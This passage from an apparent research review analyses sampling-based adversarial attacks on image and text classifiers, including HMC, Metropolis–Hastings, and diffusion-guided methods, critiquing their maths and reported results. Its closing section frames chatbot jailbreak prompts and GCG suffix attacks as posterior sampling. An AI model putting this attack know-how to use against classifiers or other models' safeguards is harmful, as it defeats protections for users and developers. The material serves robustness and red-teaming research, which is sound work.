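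Langevin dynamics has no acceptance step to correct its errors. Its samples become exact only as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity (*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, 2021). A typical attack runs for a few dozen steps, so its result still depends heavily on the starting point.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes longer strides. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, compare it to a hockey puck that slides without friction over an uneven surface. The height of the surface is the potential energy, U(x) = −log p(x). For the density above, this is −L(x, y)/τ plus a constant, so strong adversarial inputs lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

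1. Give the puck a random push by drawing a momentum v from a Gaussian.
2. Simulate its slide with leapfrog steps, which alternately update v from the slope and x from v.
3. Compute the total energy H = U(x) + |v|²/2 before and after the slide. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)).

An exact simulation would conserve energy, and the third step would accept every end point, so this step only corrects for numerical error. It needs no q terms because leapfrog steps are reversible (flipping the momentum retraces the path) and preserve volume. The third step no longer gives the right distribution if the updates lack these properties.

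### HMCAM

Wang and colleagues' attack, HMC with accumulated momentum (HMCAM), uses HMC and is designed to produce a varied sequence of adversarial examples in a single run, in proportions that reflect the underlying distribution.

Their derivation starts from the wrong posterior. They multiply a uniform prior over the ε-ball by p(y | x′), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The resulting posterior favours inputs that the classifier gets right, because its potential energy is the loss, whereas an attack needs the negative of the loss.

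The algorithm still increases the loss, because its updates follow the gradient upwards and its acceptance rule is also reversed. It accepts an end point with probability min(1, exp(H_after − H_before)), where H = L + |v|, so it favours a high loss but also a large momentum. The matching joint density is proportional to exp(L + |v|), which grows without limit as |v| grows and so cannot be a probability distribution.

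The momentum updates are a further problem. HMCAM sets v to zero at the start of each sample, with no random push, and then repeats three operations:

1. Replace v by 0.95v + 0.05∇ₓL.
2. Move each pixel in the direction of the sign of v, by a smaller amount where the squared gradients have been larger.
3. Project the image back into the ε-ball.

The starting point determines the whole path. The algorithm uses its only random number to decide whether to accept the end point, and it should nearly always accept because the path climbs the loss. The path is also not reversible. Projection erases how far a pixel would have moved beyond the ball, and multiplying the momentum by 0.95 at every step shrinks any difference in starting momentum to 8% after 50 steps. The acceptance rule assumes that no information is lost in this way.

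Wang and colleagues do address one such flaw. They argue that earlier gradient attacks are special cases of HMC in which the momentum is the current gradient, so it depends on the position in a way that HMC does not allow. HMCAM instead uses a weighted average of gradients in which the newest has a weight of only 0.05, which they say greatly reduces the dependence. But the rest of the average comes from earlier gradients on the same path, and Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients in an attack are nearly parallel.

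HMCAM is therefore better understood as an optimiser than as a sampler, and its results fit that reading. In the main experiments, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, it drew two samples of 50 steps each. Wang and colleagues also ran the same updates as one path of 100 steps, without sampling. These are the success rates of examples made on a ResNeXt:

| Attack | ResNeXt (white-box) | DenseNet | ResNet32 | VGG16 | Adversarially trained ResNet32 |
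|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.60% | 69.13% | 65.48% | 35.19% | 6.55% |
| PGD with momentum | 98.02% | 76.55% | 72.81% | 38.50% | 10.11% |
| HMCAM's updates, no sampling | 97.65% | 77.09% | 74.42% | 42.73% | 13.48% |
| HMCAM | 97.75% | 78.37% | 74.92% | 42.53% | 14.11% |

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues mistakenly give 42.53% as the rate for PGD with momentum against DenseNet. That figure is HMCAM's rate against VGG16, and the mistake inflates a lead of 1.8 percentage points to 36.

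Wang and colleagues tested 16 pairs of surrogate and victim models. On average, momentum added 4.1 points to PGD, HMCAM's step rule added another 2.1, and drawing two samples instead of one added 1.0. The one-sample and two-sample versions of HMCAM both compute 100 gradients, and the second sample starts where the first one ended, so the 1.0-point gain may come only from resetting the momentum halfway. They also do not specify whether an attack on an image counts as successful when either of its two samples fools the victim, which would give HMCAM a second attempt.

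Sampling raised the success rate most in white-box attacks on VGG16, from 86.8% to 93.3%. PGD succeeded only 80.6% of the time there, so gradient search was probably getting stuck, and the reset may have helped it escape.

Targeted white-box attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet model show the same pattern. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, HMCAM succeeded on 17.3% of images after ten steps and PGD on 5.5%. After 100 steps, the rates were 35.1% and 31.0%. HMCAM's large early lead shrank with more steps, which is typical of a faster optimiser.

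The evidence that the samples are varied is weaker. Wang and colleagues show a two-dimensional t-SNE map of 500 samples for one image, but t-SNE does not preserve distances. They also attacked three commercial face-recognition services with ten pairs of faces and five samples per pair. They counted a success only if all five samples worked, a test that five near-identical images could pass as easily as five different ones. HMCAM succeeded on eight pairs against Clarifai, two against AWS and one against Azure.

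### Sampling sentences

Metropolis–Hastings suits text better than images. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount along a gradient, and a language model, which gives a probability to every sentence, provides an informative prior. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, sample from

π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

where LM(x) is the language model's probability for the sentence x and C(ỹ | x) is the victim's probability for a wrong label ỹ. The second factor is a true probability, so π is a proper posterior over sentences, given the wrong label.

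Suppose the current sentence has a language-model probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the victim model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2. A proposed rewording is less fluent, at 4 × 10⁻¹¹, but raises the victim's probability to 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the current sentence and 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the rewording. If each sentence is equally likely to be proposed from the other, the acceptance ratio is 1.8, so the chain accepts the rewording. It would accept the reverse move with probability 1/1.8, or about 0.56, whereas an optimiser would never go back. Since 2 × 1 = 3.6 × (1/1.8), once the chain has settled it moves between the two sentences equally often in each direction.

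The example also shows how much the prior can restrain the attack. The victim's probability starts at 0.2, so it can rise at most fivefold. A rewording that makes the sentence a hundred times less probable therefore has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, however well it fools the victim.

The attack goes through the sentence word by word, proposing a replacement, an insertion or a deletion at each. Two language models, one forward and one backward, shortlist 30 candidate words, and the attack picks one with probability proportional to π. A white-box version also uses the victim's gradient to make the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a genetic algorithm on 1,000 film reviews and 500 sentence pairs. The victim labels each review as positive or negative, and labels each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

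| Task | Attack | Success | Average queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| Film reviews | Black-box sampling | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| Film reviews | White-box sampling | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |
| Sentence pairs | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| Sentence pairs | Black-box sampling | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |
| Sentence pairs | White-box sampling | 88.6% | 525 | 332 |

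Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent sentences. The prior had its intended effect, most clearly on the sentence pairs.

However, this prior has no term for preserving the original meaning. In one example, the first sentence describes a man with a microphone in front of his mouth, and the attack changed the second from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The victim model's answer changed from "implied" to "left open", which is correct for the new sentence. Volunteers confirmed that 97% to 99% of a small sample of altered film reviews kept their original sentiment, but the attack was not allowed to change sentiment words in those reviews. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for the sentence pairs, so the success rates on that task may be inflated.

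The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so it returns the first adversarial example it finds instead of a draw from π. On the sentence pairs, the black-box version made at most 200 proposals and accepted 9.7% of them, or about 19 changes.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, add closeness to the target:

π(x′) ∝ R(x′) + λ · Sem(x′, x)

R is one minus the victim's probability for the correct label, capped at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Because of the cap, only Sem, the similarity in meaning, still matters once the attack has clearly succeeded. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

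Adding the terms instead of multiplying them makes the target very flat. With two labels and λ = 1, an original sentence that the victim classifies with full confidence scores 0 + 1 = 1. A successful attack with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Unrelated text that the victim mislabels still scores about 0.5, and there is far more of it than of close paraphrases. A chain that ran long enough to converge would therefore spend nearly all its time on unrelated text. The attack works because the chain starts at the original sentence and stops long before it converges.

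Against BERT-based classifiers, it succeeded on 81.9% of news items and 99.2% of short texts labelled by emotion. PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words with synonyms, reached 76.8% and 91.8%. When Ni and colleagues removed the Metropolis–Hastings step but kept the same proposals, success fell to 21.4% and 44.9%. This ablation overstates the value of sampling, because without an acceptance rule every random edit stays in the text, and Ni and colleagues reject examples with more than 25% of the words changed. Comparing against a rule that accepts only improvements would be more informative.

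*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) includes that comparison for its own attack, which masks three neighbouring words at a time and fills the gap with words that are likely under BERT and preserve the meaning. A score C subtracts penalties for poor fluency, for similarity below 0.95 and for failing to fool the victim model. The attack accepts a change with probability min(1, exp(C_new − C_old)). For example, a change that only lowers similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the score by 1, so the attack accepts it with probability 0.37. Every ten steps, the attack also undoes any edits that are not needed to produce the wrong label.

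The random rule succeeded more often than a greedy one on both datasets where Xu and colleagues tested it. They think the greedy rule gets stuck at local maxima. The result is good evidence for randomness in the search, but not for sampling from a posterior, because R&R deliberately leaves out the proposal correction. Xu and colleagues found that leaving it out pushes the chain towards higher scores and makes the attack more effective.

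When the proposal does not depend on the words it replaces, as when R&R fills a fixed gap, leaving out the correction makes the chain converge to a density proportional to exp(C(x)) · q(x) instead of exp(C(x)), where q(x) is the probability of proposing x. The preferences built into the proposal therefore count twice. Since R&R proposes words that are fluent and close in meaning, this usually favours good candidates, but it also makes the attack less likely to find a rare word that would work well.

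Over five datasets with a BERT victim, R&R had an average success rate of 48%. CLARE, which also masks and refills words, averaged 32%, and TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, averaged 21%. All three had to keep similarity above 0.95. This threshold matters a great deal. On news items, CLARE succeeded 28.8% of the time in this comparison but 71.3% in Ni and colleagues' test, which used a threshold of 0.5 and a different BERT-based victim.

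### Fitting Gaussians to an attack's own gradients

*Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives a distribution from the attack itself, much as SWAG derives one from a training run. Its method, ANDA, makes several copies of the image at each step of iterated FGSM, shifts each copy by a random amount and computes its gradient. It averages all the gradients so far and moves along the sign of that average. At the end, it fits a Gaussian to the stored gradients. MultiANDA runs ANDA from several random starting points, which gives a mixture of Gaussians, and averages their means.

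Fang and colleagues call the result an approximate posterior over perturbations. They rely on a theory that the iterates of stochastic gradient descent settle into a roughly Gaussian distribution near an optimum when the step size is small and constant. Under further assumptions, that distribution approximates a posterior. But an attack often has only ten steps, and ANDA includes gradients from the first one. Fang and colleagues reply that even one step of FGSM is a strong attack, so the early steps are already fairly close to the optimum. However, the Gaussian describes gradients rather than the attack's positions, and its spread comes from the random shifts. The procedure also never multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

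The samples also differ little from each other. ANDA makes each one by drawing a gradient from the Gaussian and using its sign for the final step only, so all samples share every earlier step. With ten steps of size ε/10, two samples differ by at most 0.2ε at any pixel, while two points in the ball can differ by up to 2ε.

For their main results, Fang and colleagues make one adversarial example per image from the mean gradient and do not use samples. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, MultiANDA had an average success rate of 95.2% against four ordinary ImageNet victims, compared with 87.4% for FIA, which disrupts a network's internal features, and 40.4% for iterated FGSM. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, MultiANDA and FIA tied at 79.6%.

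The advantage was larger against defended models. With ResNet-50 again, MultiANDA's success rates on five of them average 67.5%, compared with 36.4% for the best earlier attack. (Fang and colleagues report an average of 50.1% for MultiANDA, which does not match their individual rates.) These tests involve no sampling, so the gain comes from averaging gradients over shifted copies, earlier steps and several starts. In a separate test, 20 samples per image succeeded about as often as the single example, as expected, since they share all but the last step.

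### When varied samples are worth the time

Extra samples help an attacker who can submit several inputs, as long as the samples do not all fail together. If each independently has a 60% chance of fooling the victim, at least one of three works 94% of the time. If the three are near copies, the chance stays close to 60%. A good test of diversity would measure how often at least one of several samples works and compare this with PGD restarts that use the same number of gradient evaluations.

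It is hard to get more varied adversarial examples than random restarts produce. Mądry and colleagues' restarts ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, while a Markov chain with small steps tends to stay near one maximum. Successive states of a chain also resemble each other. If the correlation between successive states is 0.99 and decays geometrically, 1,000 states are equivalent to only about five independent samples.

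The one advantage of a converged chain is that its samples follow a known density. PGD restarts more often return maxima that are easier to reach from a random start, a weighting that nobody chose. This difference matters to a tester who wants an average over adversarial inputs, such as the fraction of a classifier's errors at a given temperature that fall into a dangerous class, but not to an attacker who needs only one input that works.

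For text, fluency and success rate are stronger reasons than variety to use a slower search. Ni and colleagues' attack took 120 seconds per text on the emotion data, while PWWS took 0.7 seconds. For 500 texts, that is almost 17 hours against six minutes. An auditor could run PWWS first and use the slower attack only on the 8% or so of texts where PWWS fails, which would take about an hour and a half in total if those texts take no longer to attack than the rest.

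## What does a learned prior over natural images add?

The attacks on sentences had the advantage of a language model as a prior, which favours fluent text. The attacks on images mostly weighted every image in the ε-ball equally.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by ε makes the scene look slightly more strongly lit, while brightening a random half of the pixels by ε and darkening the rest by ε makes it look speckled. Both images are exactly ε from the original under L∞. Natural changes can also fall far outside the ε-ball. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways on a black background turns some black pixels white, which is the largest possible L∞ change, but the digit is just as easy to read. A Gaussian prior centred on the original does no better, because nearly all of its draws are the original with speckle added.

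A generative model is a network that learns to produce new images resembling its training data. An attacker who uses one as the prior can make large changes to the pixels as long as the result still looks like a real photograph or handwritten digit.

### Early generative priors

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short random vector, the latent code, into an image. A trained inverter finds a code for a given image. The attack samples codes from a slowly widening region around the original image's code, generates an image from each and queries the victim model. It stops when the label changes and keeps the closest code that changed it. That code is roughly a MAP estimate, with a Gaussian prior centred on the original's code and a likelihood of one for codes that fool the victim model and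 zero for the rest. The search needs many queries, 5,000 each time it widens the region.

The attack changed the images in meaningful ways, but sometimes went too far. To change the predicted label from "church" to "tower", it sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings, so some of the edited images may really show towers.

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, used a prior in a looser sense, with no probability distribution or sampling. An untrained convolutional network fitted to a single image reproduces natural textures sooner than noise, so its structure acts as a regulariser. They fitted such a network to produce an image that was close to the original but that the victim model mislabelled.

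Their adversarial examples survived small distortions well. Against VGG-19, 63% still worked after JPEG compression, compared with 7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, their perturbations were easier to see, and people judged Carlini and Wagner's image closer to the original in 78% of comparisons. An iterated FGSM attack with an ε large enough to make the perturbation visible survived compression 99% of the time, so some of the robustness may come from the size of the perturbation rather than the prior.

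Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, did sample from a posterior. They chose target class probabilities, such as 46% for "1" and 46% for "7", and looked for images that made a digit classifier output them. The prior was a standard Gaussian over five-dimensional latent codes, and the likelihood was high when the classifier's output was close to the target. They sampled the codes with Metropolis–Hastings.

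Even with only five dimensions, the results were rough. With a variational autoencoder as the generative model, the output for the 1-versus-7 target differed from the target by an average of 6.2 percentage points per class, whereas an image that the classifier confidently called a 1 would differ by 10.8 points. With a GAN, the procedure ended with fewer than ten distinct codes.

### An adversarial distribution with a learned distance

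"Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples" gives the most complete account of a generative prior for attacks. Zhang and colleagues write the adversarial distribution as a product of two densities. With ỹ for the label that the attacker wants,

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′ | ỹ) · p_dis(x′ | x)

For a penalised attack, the victim term p_vic is exp(−c₂ · f(x′)) and the distance term p_dis is exp(−c₁ · D(x, x′)). Langevin dynamics samples from their product. The proof relies on a known convergence result for Langevin updates that clip each pixel to its valid range.

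D does not have to be a distance, because the sampler only needs the score of p_dis, the gradient of log p_dis. An attacker can therefore replace the Gaussian with any density that is high for images with the same meaning as x, provided its score is available.

Zhang and colleagues build such a density in two ways. For handwritten digits, they choose transformations that they believe preserve meaning, such as shifts, small rotations and smooth bending. They apply these to a single original thousands of times and fit an energy-based model, with a density of the form exp(−E_θ(x)), to the results. Choosing the transformations requires the attacker's judgement, because some would change the meaning, such as turning a 6 upside down to make a 9. For photographs, they take a diffusion model already trained on many images and fine-tune it on the one original.

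The victim term needs care too, because a good classifier pulls x′ towards real members of the target class. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from p_vic alone, an ordinary digit classifier gave indistinct shapes, while an adversarially trained one gave clearly readable digits of the target class. With a simple distance term, the result shows a faint overlay of the target digit. To limit this, they use Carlini and Wagner's loss for digits, which drops to zero once the target label has the highest score, whereas cross-entropy would keep falling as confidence grew.

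This choice also makes the distribution easier to interpret. Every successful x′ has f = 0, so the victim term is the same for all of them. Zhang and colleagues discard all samples that fail to fool the victim (rejection sampling). If the sampler has converged, the remaining images follow p_dis conditional on success. This is a Bayesian posterior whose likelihood is one or zero, and it does not depend on the arbitrary weight c₂.

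A later selection step undoes this. Zhang and colleagues keep the samples that a second classifier most strongly assigns to the original class, then take the ones with the highest density under the energy-based model, so the final images are not random draws.

Each method produced 1,800 targeted adversarial examples, using an adversarially trained network as the surrogate. Each was adjusted until about 90% of its images kept their original meaning, as judged by five human annotators.

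| Attack | Kept original meaning | Surrogate (white-box) | Ordinary ResNet | Adversarially trained ResNet | Certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.4% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Gaussian distance term | 89.3% | 30.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| stAdv, which moves pixels around | 90.1% | 29.4% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Learned distance term | 92.6% | 100% | 24.3% | 18.5% | 39.2% |

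The 100% success rate comes from rejection sampling, which removes every failure before the rate is calculated. The transfer results are more informative. Attacks using the learned term succeeded two to three times as often as those using the Gaussian one, though the selection step may account for some of that gain. The certified defence guarantees correct labels only for small pixel changes, so an attack that shifts and bends the digit can get past it without violating the guarantee.

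On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, people saw each original beside its altered version for ten seconds and had to pick the altered one. If they could not tell the images apart, they would pick wrongly half the time. Raising the weight c of the victim term makes the attack stronger and more visible:

| Attack | Average success on eight other models | People picked the wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, c = 5 | 51.6% | 31.2% |
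| Learned distance, c = 10 | 55.9% | 28.3% |
| Learned distance, c = 20 | 59.6% | 25.4% |
| cAdv, which changes colours | 55.2% | 16.9% |
| NCF, which recolours regions | 66.2% | 2.6% |

Images altered using the learned prior were harder to spot than those altered using cAdv, at about the same success rate, but people still identified the altered photograph about 70% of the time. The attacker also has to fine-tune a diffusion model for every image, which takes much longer than running PGD.

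### From Bayes' rule to guidance

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of T steps. During training, it sees images at every noise level. The noisy version of a clean image x₀ at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ξ

where ξ is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network ε_θ learns to predict ξ. Its prediction also gives the score of the noisy images, since ∇log p(x_t) is approximately −ε_θ(x_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t).

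Suppose the attacker wants natural images that the victim labels ỹ. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | ỹ) = p(x_t) · p(ỹ | x_t) / p(ỹ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(ỹ) vanishes from the gradient because it does not depend on x_t:

∇log p(x_t | ỹ) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(ỹ | x_t)

The posterior score is the prior score plus the classifier score. Adding the classifier score during generation is called guidance. Researchers first used it to make diffusion models generate images of a requested class. An attacker instead conditions the diffusion model on the true class, such as a hamster, and computes the classifier score from the victim model. The two conditions don't conflict, because conditioning on ỹ requires only that the victim output ỹ.

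Each denoising step normally draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the log-likelihood is roughly linear near μ, with slope g, multiplying the Gaussian by the likelihood gives approximately another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean μ + Σg. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slope of 5, the mean moves by 0.1² × 5 = 0.05, or half a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for their adversarial distribution. They divide the victim term evenly over the T steps, so their shift is (c/T)Σg.

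### Why guidance only approximates the posterior

The formula needs p(ỹ | x_t), the probability that the victim will output ỹ for the finished image, given the noisy image x_t at step t. This is the victim's output averaged over all the clean images that x_t could become. Computing it exactly would mean finishing the generation many times at every step.

One shortcut is to give x_t itself to the victim. But the victim learned from clean images, so its gradient on a very noisy one may have little to do with the final label. Zhang and colleagues instead use the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image,

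x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This estimate is the average of the possible clean images, but the correct value is the average of the victim's outputs on those images. Suppose x_t could become either of two images with equal probability, and the victim assigns ỹ a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The correct value is 0.5. The estimate is a blurred mixture of the two images, and the victim could assign ỹ almost any probability for that mixture.

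Attackers also multiply the classifier score by a guidance scale s, which on a clean image raises the likelihood to the power s. If two images are equally natural and the victim model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second under the posterior. With s = 10, it is about 58 times as likely. A large scale therefore pushes the result towards the few images to which the victim model gives the highest probabilities.

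Scaled guidance does not sample correctly even from this sharpened distribution. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and with s = 2, the correct term at the noisy step is the average of the squares, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Guidance instead uses the square of the average, 0.5² = 0.25. The errors shrink as the noise disappears, which is one reason attackers often apply guidance only in the last steps.

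### Image quality under strong guidance

AdvDiff, an attack by Dai, Liang and Xiao, adds the victim's gradient to the denoising steps and generates images without starting from a photograph. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) builds on the same idea. At each step, the diffusion model first denoises as normal towards the true class y. The attack then adds σ_t² · s · ∇log p(ỹ | x), where σ_t² is the step's noise variance. If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, ScoreAdv finds the regions that matter most for the photograph's correct label and blends them into the generated image at every step. It generates each image up to three times, using the victim's gradient on the finished image to adjust the starting noise for the next attempt.

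Huang and Tang set s to 0.3, which on its own would weaken the likelihood. The repeated attempts and the gradient added to the starting noise strengthen the attack again, so we can infer little from s about which distribution the images come from. When the victim is a classifier, ScoreAdv gives it the noisy image directly. For face recognition, Huang and Tang use the estimated clean image and explain that the noisy one would mislead a model trained on clean data, but this argument applies to classifiers too.

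In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv had a white-box success rate of 97.6%, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff and 94.4% for PGD. On nine other models, the average success rate was 51.2% for ScoreAdv, 49.7% for AdvDiff and 23.8% for PGD. The two attacks with a generative prior transferred much better than PGD, but ScoreAdv's own additions gained little over AdvDiff. With VGG19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv's average lead over AdvDiff was 7.2 points, but it fell to 2.7 points when two MLP-Mixer target models were excluded.

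Huang and Tang also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. Two diffusion attacks, ScoreAdv and AdvDiffuser, scored 44.9 and 45.4, while PGD scored 72.7. Huang and Tang did not include AdvDiff in this comparison. They found that ScoreAdv's images got worse when the guidance scale was too high.

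Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, propose an explanation and a remedy. They split the victim's gradient w into a part parallel to the diffusion model's score s and a part perpendicular to it. Moving along the score changes how probable the image is under the model. Moving perpendicular to it keeps the probability the same, at least for a small step. DPAC therefore removes the parallel part:

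u = w − (w · s / s · s) · s

For example, if s = (3, 4) and w = (2, 1), the part of w parallel to s is (1.2, 1.6), and DPAC moves along the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). It scales this vector to a fixed length η and adds it after each of the last 20% of the denoising steps.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,300 generated images from 100 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 as both guide and victim. They ran their own version of AdvDiff with the same fixed-length steps, so that only the direction differed:

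| Step length η | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | DPAC success | DPAC FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.4 | 50.1% | 35.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 35.0 | 97.9% | 34.6 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.7 | 100% | 33.9 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.9 | 99.9% | 35.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.4 | 99.6% | 44.9 |

At η = 10, AdvDiff's images collapsed into distorted shapes and colours, and DPAC avoided much of the damage. But AdvDiff already succeeded on every image at η = 1, so an attacker with access to the victim model has no reason to use ten times as much guidance. DPAC's best FID at 100% success is less than one point better than AdvDiff's, and FID is imprecise with only 1,300 images. Stronger guidance might help examples transfer to other models, which would make DPAC more useful, but this experiment measured success only on the model that guided the attack.

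The fixed step length may also have contributed to the collapse. In the Bayesian formula, the shift shrinks with Σ as the noise disappears, but in this experiment the shift had a fixed length even in the late steps, regardless of Σ. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their main theoretical result, which relates the total squared guidance to the distance between the guided and unguided processes, no longer applies directly to fixed-length steps. They also report that DPAC needs about 66% less "energy" than AdvDiff, but they compute this from the gradient before scaling, so it does not mean that DPAC moves the images less.

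DPAC also departs further from posterior sampling. The posterior score includes the whole classifier score, but DPAC removes the part parallel to the prior score. This may give better pictures, though the samples no longer come from the posterior distribution.

### Guidance without the victim's gradient

The methods so far need gradients from the victim or from a surrogate. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate them from queries instead. ("Score-based" in their title refers to the victim's output probabilities, not to the gradient of a log density.) They start from Zhang and colleagues' adversarial distribution and proceed as follows:

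1. Run the diffusion process backwards from the original photograph to get a noisy latent code that leads back to it.
2. Remove some noise with a normal denoising step.
3. Run a query attack, such as NES or the bandit attack, on the partly denoised code, with at most Q queries and a limit on the size of the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The denoising steps are deterministic, so the diffusion model keeps the image plausible but the method doesn't sample from a posterior.

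Over eleven ImageNet victim models, this attack reduced average accuracy to 12.1% with 720 queries per image, at an FID of 59.6. The best transfer attack in the comparison reduced it to 17.7%, at an FID of 72.0. But a transfer attack uses no queries, so the gain mainly shows the benefit of 720 queries. Testing the generative prior itself would require giving a pixel-space attack the same number of queries and comparing the two attacks at equal image quality.

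Chen and colleagues add a second kind of guidance, which again comes from Bayes' rule. Rearranging the formula gives

∇log p(ỹ | x_t) = ∇log p(x_t | ỹ) − ∇log p(x_t)

A diffusion model that accepts class prompts can estimate both terms on the right, so it contains its own classifier. At each step, the attacker uses one query to find the victim's most probable wrong label and steers towards that class. Steering this way cut average accuracy by another 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the query attack.

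However, the gradient now reflects what the diffusion model has learned about class ỹ rather than how the victim classifies images. Following it makes the image look more like a real example of the wrong class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an alternative that searches for a small change to the original prompt. With 60 queries per step for the main attack, the alternative lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. It adds 61 queries per step, roughly doubling the total.

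### Does the image still belong to its class?

Restricting changes to an ε-ball makes it unlikely that an attack turns a photograph of a hamster into one of a guinea pig. Without that limit, the attacker may count the victim model's label of "guinea pig" as an error when the image now shows one.

A generative prior does not remove this problem, because a search for the victim's errors also finds the generator's errors. Suppose a model of handwritten 1s produces 100,000 digits, of which 100 actually look like 7s. The victim classifies all 100 as 7s, and also mistakes 50 of the genuine 1s for 7s. Of the 150 images that count as successful attacks, two-thirds really show a 7. If the victim improves and mistakes only ten genuine 1s, that share rises to 91%. An attacker therefore has more reason to inspect successful samples when the victim is more accurate.

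The choice of target can make this worse. Lee and colleagues always aim for the next label in ImageNet's list, where related classes are often neighbours, so a great white shark becomes a tiger shark and a cock becomes a hen. FID cannot detect such a change, because a convincing picture of a tiger shark is as realistic as one of a great white.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turn the objection into a definition. Let x be an image that the victim classifies correctly. An altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example only if it meets three conditions:

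- The label that people most often give it is the same as for the original.
- The victim gives it a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified it looks is within a tolerance Δ of the average for real images.

They set Δ to 0.2 on their rating scale. The third condition requires a study to show that any difference is small. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study has too few participants.

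SCOOTER is also a procedure for testing attacks this way with people recruited online. Participants first take a comprehension test, and a colour-blindness test because many of these attacks alter colours. They then rate real and altered ImageNet images in a session of about 18 minutes, with checks for inattention. Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people on three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models.

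People could tell real images from those produced by each of the six attacks, which contradicts the common claim that such changes are imperceptible and agrees with Zhang and colleagues' test, where people usually found the altered photograph. Fazlija and colleagues cite evidence that automatic measures predict human perception poorly, so these measures are a weak substitute for studies with people. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images, consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks, so it could serve as a first filter but would miss some attacks that people notice.

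These ratings test the third condition but not the first, because a badly recoloured hamster is still a hamster and a flawless picture may show a different animal. Whether the change is visible matters to an attacker who has to get an image past a human moderator. If no person will see the image, only its class matters. The best direct evidence on class is Zhang and colleagues' digit test, in which annotators still recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the images. The other 7.4% should not count as successful attacks, and digits are much simpler than photographs.

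Booth and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the question. They would train the generative model on every class except one, and then sample images that the classifier confidently assigns to the missing class. The classifier would be wrong about every such image, as long as the generative model never produces the missing class by accident. A model that has seen many 1s but no 7s could still draw a 1 with a long top stroke, so someone would have to look at the samples here too.

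## How are adversarial prompts for language models sampled from a posterior?

The Metropolis–Hastings attacks on text edit one sentence at a time and start again for every new text. Researchers who attack chatbots often use a second language model, the attacker, to write whole prompts. This is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A successful prompt, called a jailbreak, gets the victim chatbot to give a response that its developers trained it to withhold.

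For a given harmful behaviour, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over prompts x:

p(x | harmful) ∝ p(harmful | x) · p(x)

The likelihood is the probability that the victim responds harmfully to the prompt x, and the prior p(x) favours fluent text. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so this likelihood is a real probability, unlike the untargeted score in image attacks. The standard gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps tokens (words or pieces of words) in a suffix to make a compliant answer more probable. It has no prior, and the suffix is often gibberish.

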